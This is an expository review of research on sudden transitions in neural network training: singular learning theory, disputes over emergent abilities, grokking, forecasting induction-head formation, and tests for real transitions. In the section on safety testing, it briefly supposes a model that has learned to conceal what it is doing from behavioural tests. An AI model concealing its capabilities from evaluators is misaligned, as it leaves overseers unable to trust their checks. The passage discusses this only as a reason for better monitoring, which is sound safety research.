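The agenda is based on *singular learning theory*, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. A Bayesian learner has a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings and updates it as data arrive. In networks, where many settings can produce the same behaviour, most of the probability can jump from one region of settings to another when there is enough data to justify a more complex but more accurate solution. The agenda's main tool for detecting such jumps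 is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures this kind of complexity around a trained model.

Actual training differs from Bayesian learning because a single model follows one path through the parameter space. Hoogland and colleagues concede that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for one particle. They still conjecture that most transitions observed in training are Bayesian, since the shape of the loss landscape governs both processes. Their evidence in 2023 came from toy models. Olli Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024) describes one such study, in which ordinary training went through some, but not all, of the transitions that occurred in Bayesian learning.

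Hoogland and colleagues list four ways the agenda could fail, which are in effect the opposites of its premises. Transitions might be too rare, with nearly everything except large structures like induction heads forming gradually. They might be too frequent to sort through. Each one might involve most of the network, making it as hard to explain as the whole model. Or the structures might be too isolated to combine into an overall account. The post offers some evidence against the third possibility: networks can perform very well even when training can move their parameters in only a few directions.

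Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised two of these worries in the comments on *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*. He expects models to learn the behaviours that matter for safety diffusely, across a large fraction of their parameters. Such learning might involve no transitions, or a huge number of tiny ones that average out into something messier. He also questioned how to interpret existing results. Researchers using the LLC had found stages in the training of a 3-million-parameter language model, including the formation of induction heads. Greenblatt thought there was a simpler explanation, arguing that we should expect S-shaped learning curves whenever an ability needs several components that are of little use separately.

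Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of the agenda, agreed that the number of transitions was a legitimate concern. He suggested measuring the LLC separately for parts of a network, which might distinguish changes that a measurement of the whole network would combine. Barez and colleagues report that this approach can distinguish types of attention head in a two-layer model, but that it takes a lot of computation and researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models.

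Murfet also pointed to a prediction he had drawn from the theory in 2023, that training should include stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. He and his colleagues later found one such stage in a small language model and two in transformers trained on linear regression. These stages would be easy to miss by watching only the loss. Greenblatt agreed that such results show the theory has some grounding in reality, but he wanted evidence that it improves predictions of what a model will do. These examples come from small models, so they don't establish whether the behaviours that worry him in much larger systems arise in the same way.

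A more sympathetic critic, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, questioned the emphasis on transitions in a review of Hoogland and colleagues' post. She considers it more important to explain how networks generalise to new data, which singular learning theory might do whether or not networks learn in discrete steps. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents the theory in similarly broad terms, as a way to relate training data to a model's internal structure and so predict how the model will generalise.

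### Studying training history without singling out transitions

Naomi Saphra, a co-author of the BERT study, argues for examining training, and her argument would hold even if most learning turned out to be gradual. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, criticises researchers who explain a finished model without considering how it developed. She takes her title and most of her examples from biology. A feature of a trained network may be vestigial or a useless side effect of training, or it may have been a prerequisite for something else or have won out over a competing feature. Researchers often can't tell which of these is true from a single checkpoint.

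Saphra's own example, which involves no sudden change in ability, comes from text classifiers that she and her co-authors trained with different seeds. The classifiers fell into clusters that generalised differently. Runs might have become trapped in different regions of the loss landscape, or one cluster might have consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the other. Looking at several checkpoints, the researchers found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some others moved to the better cluster.

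Saphra recommends that anyone who analyses a trained model repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints. She adds that some simple claims need no training history, and that causal claims need interventions as well as observation. Hoogland, replying to a comment on the 2023 post, said the two proposals were largely the same and differed mainly in the emphasis on transitions. Saphra's recommendation is much safer because it doesn't depend on how much structure forms suddenly. It also gives less guidance, since a set of checkpoints does not by itself show which changes are worth explaining.

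### Sudden abilities and safety testing

If abilities developed steadily, a developer could test a model partway through training and extrapolate. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Hoogland and colleagues' post that transitions are strategically crucial because they are the points at which extrapolation fails. Olsson and colleagues had raised the same concern about harmful behaviour that emerges abruptly. This argument relies on a weaker assumption than the developmental agenda does, because even if nearly all learning is gradual, one dangerous ability that arrives suddenly is enough to make earlier tests misleading.

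Developers can respond to sudden changes by testing more often. Greenblatt observed that researchers can check what a model is good at across training. A transition that lasts a thousand steps will not surprise a developer who runs the right test every hundred. Internal monitoring is worth the trouble only if it gives an earlier warning than behavioural tests, or if those tests are expensive or unreliable. They would be unreliable, for example, if a model had learned to conceal what it was doing.

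Internal changes do sometimes come before the ability appears, as the syntactic attention in BERT did. But Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective. Researchers typically work out a mechanism in the finished model, choose a quantity that tracks it, and then measure that quantity in earlier checkpoints. By then they know that the ability appeared and what to look for. This procedure also doesn't show how often the same signal would rise in a run where the ability never appeared. The survey finds no demonstration that the LLC, in particular, can predict a transition.

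*Feature Lottery?* (2026) trained a vision model normally for two epochs (passes through the data), then altered the training procedure in various ways. Removing one stabilising component or using very small batches made an internal signal diverge from that of a normal run about eight epochs before accuracy did. But the study chose its thresholds afterwards, ran one seed per condition, and cautions against treating these lead times as reliable. With small batches, the early signal preceded an improvement in accuracy, so a signal of this kind would not show whether the coming change was good or bad.

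### What forecasts have achieved

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, forecast sudden abilities without looking inside the model. They fine-tune models, which means training them further on examples of one task. A model that can only guess at a task when given a few examples in a prompt may do better than guessing after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning reveals the ability in weaker models. Using more fine-tuning data reveals it in even weaker models.

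They describe performance with a line that stays flat and then rises once the model's general loss $L$ falls below a threshold $E$:

$$\text{Performance} = A\max(E - L,\,0) + B$$

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The researchers fit the constants to the results of weak models, then reduce $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting $E$ is the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning. They used checkpoints from a single training run as well as models of different sizes, because models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of size.

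On four standard benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. In some cases, the method worked using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to emerge. Barez and colleagues cite this fourfold range without saying that it is the best case. Snell and colleagues tested the method mainly on tasks for which the answer was already known. The method also requires someone to have thought of the ability and collected examples of it, which limits its use against unexpected dangers.

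Howe used measurements of the circuit itself to forecast a transition, and this work is the closest so far to the prospective test that Barez and colleagues call for. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. Induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the previous-token head passed a fixed threshold. Induction almost always emerged earlier in runs where that head formed earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). It emerged within the forecast range of 300 steps in all 15 runs held back for testing.

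A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it was detecting the transition as it began. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to new runs. It was correct for 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and for 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

The study also measured false alarms, using models that could not develop induction because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. It found none in the original language. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token is useful even without induction. The previous-token head formed in all ten runs where induction was impossible, and the simple rule gave a false alarm every time. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same time eliminated the false alarms and gave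 a median warning of 1,900 steps.

The delay of 975 steps changed with the training settings, and halving the learning rate more than doubled it. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the warning typically came 84% of the way from the start of training to the transition. This rule was then correct for all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not tried before.

These results come from a single-author preprint about very small models, and the forecasts are possible only because earlier research had identified the component to watch. Researchers can't properly test the forecasts on public checkpoints, because all five Pythia models that Howe examined go through the transition at the same checkpoint, which leaves no variation in timing to predict.

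The same paper contains a warning about signals chosen without a known mechanism. Howe also studied small networks that start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data. One internal signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice, but it produced false alarms in a preregistered test on new runs, and it turned out to detect mostly the researcher's interventions on training.

### From a warning to an intervention

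Hoogland and colleagues hoped that developers might eventually prevent dangerous abilities from forming, or stop training when a warning appeared. According to Barez and colleagues, this would require a developer to set an acceptable range for some quantity in advance and monitor it at each checkpoint. If the quantity left that range, the developer would change the data or the model, or return to an earlier checkpoint, and then test whether the problem was gone. Barez and colleagues find no published system that does all of this at scale.

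The closest example they describe is from fine-tuning. Researchers identify a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery, track movement along it, and counteract the change while training continues. This method requires someone to describe the trait in advance, but it does not depend on a sudden transition.

The timing of an intervention may matter as much as the warning. When Chen and colleagues stopped penalising syntactic attention well before or after the rival strategy emerged, BERT was harmed little or not at all. When they stopped midway through that transition, the model was substantially worse on every measure. A developer who waits until a transition is under way to change the training might therefore do so at the worst time.

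## Telling a real transition from an apparent one

A transition is useful to interpretability and safety work only if it is real. Even without a real transition, a graph can be flat and then steep because of how researchers score a model, which checkpoints they plot or how they combine runs. When behaviour does jump, the mechanism behind it may still have been developing for a long time.

### Scores that turn steady improvement into a jump

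The best-known dispute about false transitions concerns model size, but the same reasoning applies to checkpoints. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. In one of its examples, a test of short sums such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at small sizes and well above chance at 13 billion parameters.

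Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mainly from the choice of score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting each token right | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
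|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

From 0.80 onwards, the gains per token shrink, but the gains in the all-or-nothing score grow slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues combine this with the observation that loss tends to fall smoothly as models get larger. If the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$, the chance of getting $L$ tokens right is

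$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx \left[\exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)\right]^{L}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. For large $L$, this curve stays near zero and then climbs steeply, although nothing abrupt has happened to the loss. The researchers acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, but the approximation produces curves much like the published ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out two problems with the data. Small tests are likely to miss rare successes. A model that gets each token right half the time answers about one in 1,000 questions correctly if the answers are ten tokens long, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. There may also be too few large models to show the shape of the rise. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

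"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that an apparent jump in ability can come from how answers are scored. The paper tests this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the same answers were scored by the number of token edits needed to correct them instead of by exact match, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, over 92% of the claims of emergence used exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

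Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match can hide gradual gains, and they showed that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved even in small models whose scores were near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation at best, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is not a long string. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice accuracy also has a cutoff. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.34 to 0.36 while the leading wrong option stays at 0.35, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1. The jumps they examined in LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

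The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes the conclusion that changing the metric makes emergence disappear. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps, which divides the total change in performance by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. This is below the cutoff, despite the leap from 20% to 90%. The criticism weakens the finding that at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics show possible emergence, but not the 92% figure, which comes from a hand-labelled list of claims.

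Exact match can still be the right score for practical purposes. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so a sudden rise in correct sums may matter a great deal to a user. But that rise does not show that something inside the model changed equally suddenly.

The evidence for induction heads largely avoids this objection, since both loss and the prefix-matching score are continuous. But a continuous measure can also make a change look more sudden than it is. Suppose a head attends over 100 positions, and its query-key score for the right one exceeds the others by 0, 2, 4, 6 and then 8 at evenly spaced checkpoints. Softmax converts these equal steps into attention weights of 0.01, 0.07, 0.36, 0.80 and 0.97, which follow an S-shaped curve. Plotting the scores before softmax as well as the weights after it would show whether the underlying change was also sudden.

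### Thresholds in continuous scores

Some plateaus in performance remain even when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested their checkpoints on 12 datasets. They plotted performance against training loss instead of model size, and the results for all three models fell on nearly the same curve. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were two sets of exam questions (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese) and two sets of mathematical word problems.

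For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It stayed flat until about the same loss. The Brier score did improve earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument would predict, but Du and colleagues explain why this need not be progress on the task. On a question with four options, the score is

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{j=1}^{4}(y_j-\hat y_j)^2$$

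where $\hat y_j$ is the model's probability for option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. One that always gives the first option 0.7 and the others 0.1 averages 1.02 if the correct answers are evenly distributed. That model could improve from 1.02 to 0.75 merely by becoming less confident, without learning a single answer. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75.

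This is good evidence that some abilities have a starting point that does not depend on a cutoff in the score, but weaker evidence that they change suddenly. Du and colleagues describe a gradual climb after the threshold, and their checkpoints are about 43 billion tokens apart, roughly 17 times the width of the window in which induction heads formed. Loss also falls slowly late in training, so a change that looks sharp when plotted against loss can take a long stretch of training. They also did not repeat the continuous measurements on the word problems, which they scored by exact match.

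It is also unclear how far the exam score measures knowledge of the subject rather than the ability to answer in the multiple-choice format. A model needs both, and earlier research attributes the jumps on MMLU to the format. A model could therefore accumulate knowledge for a long time while its probability for the correct letter stayed at 25%, and a continuous score based on that probability would not show the gain.

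### Runs that fall into separate groups

Most graphs of ability against model size show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models to find out how much the result depends on the random seed.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied model size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, and trained 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that did poorly.

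An average over such runs describes neither group. Suppose that successful runs score 95% and failed ones 5%, and that success becomes more likely as models grow:

| Share of runs that succeed | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 14% | 32% | 59% | 86% |
| Median accuracy | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |

The average across runs rises steadily through values that no single model has, which hides the fact that each model either has the ability or lacks it. The median jumps even though the only change is a gradual rise in the chance of success. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern. The most common result jumped at a particular size, while the share of successful runs and the accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually.

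A researcher with one run per size could therefore see either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the random seeds. Zhao and colleagues produced both kinds of curve for the same task by picking different seeds. They point out that using the same seed at two model sizes does not make the starting parameters related, so each curve connects unrelated runs.

To check whether exact match had created the two groups, they took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test. Errors are rare in long sums, so an average over all tokens would hide them. The runs still formed separate groups on this continuous measure.

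They then tried a more realistic task with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Training many such models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a finished model to random values, 80 times over. They continued training each version on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. Results for the 500-million-parameter model depended on the mixture:

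| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy across the 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most |
| 10% | One group near 0%, the other at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | Around or above 25% for all |

An accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing and means that the model did not answer in the required format. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). There were also groups among the poor performers that could be distinguished by loss but not by accuracy. The ordinary training loss showed no split, so a researcher could not have used it to identify the failed runs.

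These results complicate both sides of the debate about emergence. A better score doesn't always remove the jump, contrary to what Schaeffer and colleagues' argument would suggest. But an ability may be possible at a smaller size than the one at which it jumps in a single series of models. In the addition task, some runs began to succeed at three layers, or at two heads per layer, while most runs still failed. This group of successful runs appeared abruptly, and Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which it appeared as the minimum capacity the task requires.

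The study compares models at the end of training, so it does not show how quickly any of them acquired the ability. The Qwen2.5 runs also share most of their starting parameters, and it is uncertain whether large models trained from scratch would split in the same way.

Averaging across runs can also hide sudden changes during training if the runs go through a transition at different steps. In Howe's 30 runs of a two-layer transformer, the step at which induction appeared varied by 1,750 steps, so the average would rise across that whole range even if each run had changed within 50 steps. Researchers can avoid this by plotting runs separately or by aligning them at the transition before averaging.

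### A claimed transition in a very small model

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) report a transition that they say is not an artefact of scoring. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, with five seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split the text into words, and called a word correct if it appeared anywhere in the training text.

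Several statistics changed around epochs 230–250 of 600, while the loss curve stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The number of different incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell. Hong and Hong also counted correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words and calculated the *index of dispersion*, the variance of these counts divided by their mean. An index of 1 matches a Poisson distribution, their model of words occurring at random, and a lower index means more regular counts. The index fell from near 1 to below 1 for correct words and rose from below 1 to near 1 for incorrect words. They interpret this as a reorganisation from random to structured use of words.

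However, much of this reversal would occur without any reorganisation. Every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts always add up to 21. If each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of correct words has mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$, which gives

$$D_{\text{correct}} = 1-p, \qquad D_{\text{incorrect}} = p$$

As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the index for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the index for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. These changes occur whenever the model gets more words right, whether it improves suddenly or gradually. The same applies to the study's other main statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from a Poisson distribution. Higher accuracy alone does not explain why the index for correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the transition, or why incorrect words became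 more varied before they declined, so those observations are better evidence of a distinct event.

The measures that Hong and Hong treat as independent all come from the same generated text, so anything that alters the text will affect them all. This weakens their argument that the measures could not all jump together by accident. The way the researchers generated the text could also create a jump. By default, they always took the most probable next character. A slight change in probabilities can put a different character first, and because the model continues from that character, the rest of the text may change too. Multiple-choice accuracy has the same kind of cutoff. If the underlying probabilities were changing gradually, one would expect a smooth loss curve.

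The study shows that the change recurs across seeds, and it plots training time on a linear axis. It includes no measurements of the model's components and no interventions, and it leaves open how the change relates to the model's internals. The evidence therefore supports a fairly rapid change in generated text but doesn't establish a transition in the mechanism. A simple check would be to track the probability of "u" after "yo" at every checkpoint. Small models were already known to have transitions, because Olsson and colleagues had found one in two-layer models and linked it to particular heads.

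### Grokking: a gradual mechanism behind a sudden result

In the opposite case, a model's behaviour changes suddenly but the mechanism has been forming for much longer. The clearest example is *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later becomes able to answer new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out the algorithm behind one case and tracked it through training.

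Their task was addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but it did badly on new pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on those climbed to nearly 100%.

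The network had learned to add by rotation. It represents each number $a$ as an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding, which converts the input numbers to vectors, supplies the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle, $w_k(a+b)$, with the standard trigonometric formulas. For the cosine, this means multiplying the two cosines together and subtracting the product of the two sines.
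3. The output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a score approximately equal to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where the weights $\alpha_k$ are constants.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. A single frequency would barely distinguish this answer from the runner-up, whose cosine is 0.998. But the runner-up is different for each frequency, so adding the cosines for several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out. The trained network used five frequencies.

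Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%, which suggests that the rest of the output was mostly noise.

The researchers used their knowledge of the algorithm to construct *progress measures*, quantities that change gradually as a mechanism forms and can reveal it before behaviour changes. *Restricted loss* is the model's loss when its output keeps only the components at the algorithm's five frequencies, plus a constant. It falls as the algorithm becomes able to do the task alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing those components. A model that has memorised its answers barely uses the five frequencies, so removing them barely raises its loss. Excluded loss therefore rises when the model starts to use the algorithm for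 pairs it had memorised.

These measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls on training pairs, stays high on new ones | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat on both | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly on new pairs | Continues to fall | Levels off |

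For 8,000 epochs, neither training loss nor test loss showed that a circuit was forming. The memorised solution still contributed to the output and gave wrong answers for new pairs. During cleanup, *weight decay*, a training rule that continually shrinks the parameters, removed the memorised solution. Once the network has two ways to answer the training pairs, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller parameters, which here is the algorithm.

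Grokking involves a real transition, but the new circuit has largely formed by then. Nanda and colleagues say that grokking is not a sudden shift but a gradual strengthening of the algorithm followed by the removal of memorised parts. The algorithm did strengthen gradually, but the removal was relatively quick. The sum of the squared parameters fell smoothly while the circuit formed, then dropped sharply during the removal. A researcher who compared the network just before and after the jump in accuracy would therefore mostly see the memorised solution disappear, and might wrongly conclude that this was how the network had learned to add.

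### How far grokking applies to language models

The grokking network saw the same 3,800 or so pairs in each of its 40,000 epochs. So few examples are easy to memorise, and the long delay occurs because the memorised solution works so well on them. Language models train on far more varied text. Du and colleagues note that they usually *underfit* it, meaning they don't fully learn even their training data. They add that a model might still fit one pattern closely, such as adding numbers, so something like grokking could happen for a narrow ability.

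The delay also depends on the training conditions. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages complicated solutions), and they took much longer to grok with weaker weight decay. With enough data, the gap between training loss and test loss disappeared, but both still dropped sharply some way into training. A sudden change therefore doesn't require prior memorisation, so a language model could have one without grokking.

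The modular-addition network has one task and one main circuit, and working it out still took a lot of manual effort. A language model has many circuits that operate together, and restricted and excluded loss are defined only for modular addition. Even for that task, the researchers needed the finished network to identify the five frequencies, and they say they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

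In language models too, a mechanism may begin to form long before behaviour changes. Induction heads may be a milder case of this, since some experiments find that many heads develop gradually even though performance improves suddenly.

### Effects of axes, checkpoints and cutoffs

The scale of the horizontal axis can make a steady change look sudden. Wei and colleagues plot performance against training compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Suppose a model's accuracy rises at a constant rate from 0 to 100% over 100,000 steps. It will be 0.1% at step 100, 1% at step 1,000 and 10% at step 10,000. On a logarithmic axis that begins at step 100, accuracy stays at or below 10% for the first two-thirds of the graph and rises the other 90 percentage points in the last third.

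A linear axis exaggerates how sudden early changes are. In a run as long as Pythia's, the window in which induction heads form takes up less than 1% of the width, so any change in it looks almost vertical. On a logarithmic axis that starts at Pythia's first training step, the same window takes up about 6%. A transition's duration is more informative when given both as a share of the whole run and relative to the training that came before. For the grokking network, cleanup takes about 12% of the run and is about half as long as all the training before it.

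No choice of axis can show exactly how quickly a change happened between two widely spaced checkpoints. The jump in prefix-matching that Howe found in Pythia falls between consecutive checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, so it may have taken ten steps or nearly all 488. The data give only an upper limit on its duration, and the same is true of a jump in attention sinks between two OLMo checkpoints. Where the software and data are public, researchers can resume training from the earlier checkpoint and save more often.

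Using a cutoff to select components can make a gradual change look sudden. Many studies count the heads whose score exceeds some value and call these induction heads. If ten heads have scores between 0.30 and 0.39, and all rise by 0.1 per checkpoint, a cutoff of 0.4 makes the count go from zero to ten at the next checkpoint, although each head is changing at a constant rate. Plotting every head's score avoids the problem. Varying the cutoff also helps, because the change is steep if the transition stays at nearly the same point in training as the cutoff goes from 0.2 to 0.8, and gradual if it moves a long way.

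Selecting heads by their scores at the *end* of training causes a different problem. Scores fluctuate, so the top-scoring heads at any checkpoint will include some that score high by chance. Their scores will appear to rise towards that checkpoint even if nothing systematic happened. Researchers can reduce this effect by selecting heads on one set of texts and measuring them on another, or by selecting heads in one training run and looking for similar ones in runs with different seeds.

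### Effects of the optimiser

Some sudden changes may come from the training procedure. If the learning rate is too high, an update can damage what the model has learned, so the loss rises and then recovers. A researcher who sees only the recovery might think the model has learned something new. Nanda and colleagues mention work by Thilak and others on a related optimisation anomaly, the "slingshot mechanism", which might produce grokking even without weight decay. A jump that coincides with a loss spike or a scheduled change in the learning rate therefore needs a second run with different settings.

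A shift in timing in that second run does not prove that the event is an artefact, because real transitions also move when the settings change, as Howe found with the learning rate. There is stronger evidence of an artefact if the event disappears under gentler settings, or if the model had the ability before the spike and merely regained it.

### Tests for a transition

Five tests cover most of these problems:

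- Use a continuous measure of the ability alongside accuracy, and work out what a model with no knowledge of the task would score on it.
- Save enough checkpoints for several to fall within the change. Otherwise, report only the longest time it could have taken.
- Train several seeds and plot each one separately. Five runs can show that an event recurs, but they may miss a less common outcome. If one run in ten fails to develop the ability, there is a 59% chance that all five will succeed.
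- Measure the components that are supposed to be responsible, without a cutoff, and check whether they change before, during or after the behaviour.
- Intervene during training to block, hasten or delay the mechanism, as the smeared-key experiment did, and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

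## Why induction heads form suddenly

Each part of an induction circuit is of little use without the other. An induction head can't find the right token until a previous-token head has labelled it, and those labels don't help with copying until an induction head uses them. *Multi-Component Learning and S-Curves* (Jermyn and Shlegeris, 2022) argued that interacting parts like these often cause a loss curve to stay flat and then drop suddenly. Researchers have tested this explanation by training small transformers on artificial tasks, where they can supply each part of the circuit separately. Others have studied what determines when the circuit forms in models trained on ordinary text.

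### How interdependent parts produce a jump

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate the explanation by extending Jermyn and Shlegeris's toy model to three vectors whose product determines its output. Three single numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, show the same effect. If the correct product is 1, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$$

and training changes $a$ at the rate $bc(1-abc)$, with matching expressions for $b$ and $c$. When $b$ and $c$ are small, changing $a$ barely affects the product, so $a$ gets almost no training signal. If all three start at 0.01, they grow as follows, with time in arbitrary units:

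| Time | 0 | 90 | 98 | 99.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Loss | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

For the first 90 units of time the loss falls by only 0.2%, and then it collapses within the next 10 because the three numbers have gradually become large enough to speed up one another's growth. If $b$ and $c$ are 1 from the start, $a$ reaches 0.9 in 2.3 units, and the loss falls exponentially with no plateau.

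### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

Singh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each training sequence contains two labelled images, followed by a third image from the same class as one of them. The model has to predict the third image's label. The researchers reassign the labels at random in every sequence, so the model can't memorise them. An induction circuit can solve the task by matching the third image to the earlier image from the same class and copying the label that came after it.

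The models soon reached about 50% accuracy and stayed there for a while. Random guessing among the five possible labels would have given 20%. The models had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one, so their loss was 0.69 nats. Then the loss fell abruptly to nearly zero, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and induction heads formed.

To find out which parts of the circuit caused the plateau, the researchers used *clamping*, which means fixing chosen activations at particular values throughout training. For example, they can force one head to attend perfectly to the previous token from the first step, while the rest of the network learns around it. Unlike ablation in a finished model, clamping shows how one part affects the learning of the others. For these experiments they left only one head active in the second layer:

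| Part supplied from the start | Part left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| Whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Small plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
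| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the transition: the previous-token head, the induction head's query-key part (which does the matching) and its output-value part (which does the copying). Earlier researchers had focused on the previous-token head and matching because they assumed copying was easy to learn.

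*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), a theoretical study of a similar task, also finds three parts. It describes a small transformer's training with 19 numbers, three of which grow much larger than the rest and together form an induction head. When only those three were allowed to change, the induction head emerged in much the same way and slightly sooner, so its sudden formation doesn't require changes in the other 16.

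Clamping also shows why harder data delays the circuit. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. Increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the whole circuit. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models, because there are more tokens to copy correctly. However, the experiments ran for at most a few hundred thousand iterations on an artificial task, and clamping gives the rest of the network a perfect input that it never has in ordinary training.

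### Several heads do the same job

With all eight second-layer heads active, most became induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. When Singh and colleagues kept just one head at a time, several of the weaker ones also did well. Accuracy was about 98% both with the strongest head alone and with every head except the strongest. The heads' contributions add together, so the others can make up for a missing one. Removing heads one at a time, as Olsson and colleagues did, can therefore underestimate what each contributes.

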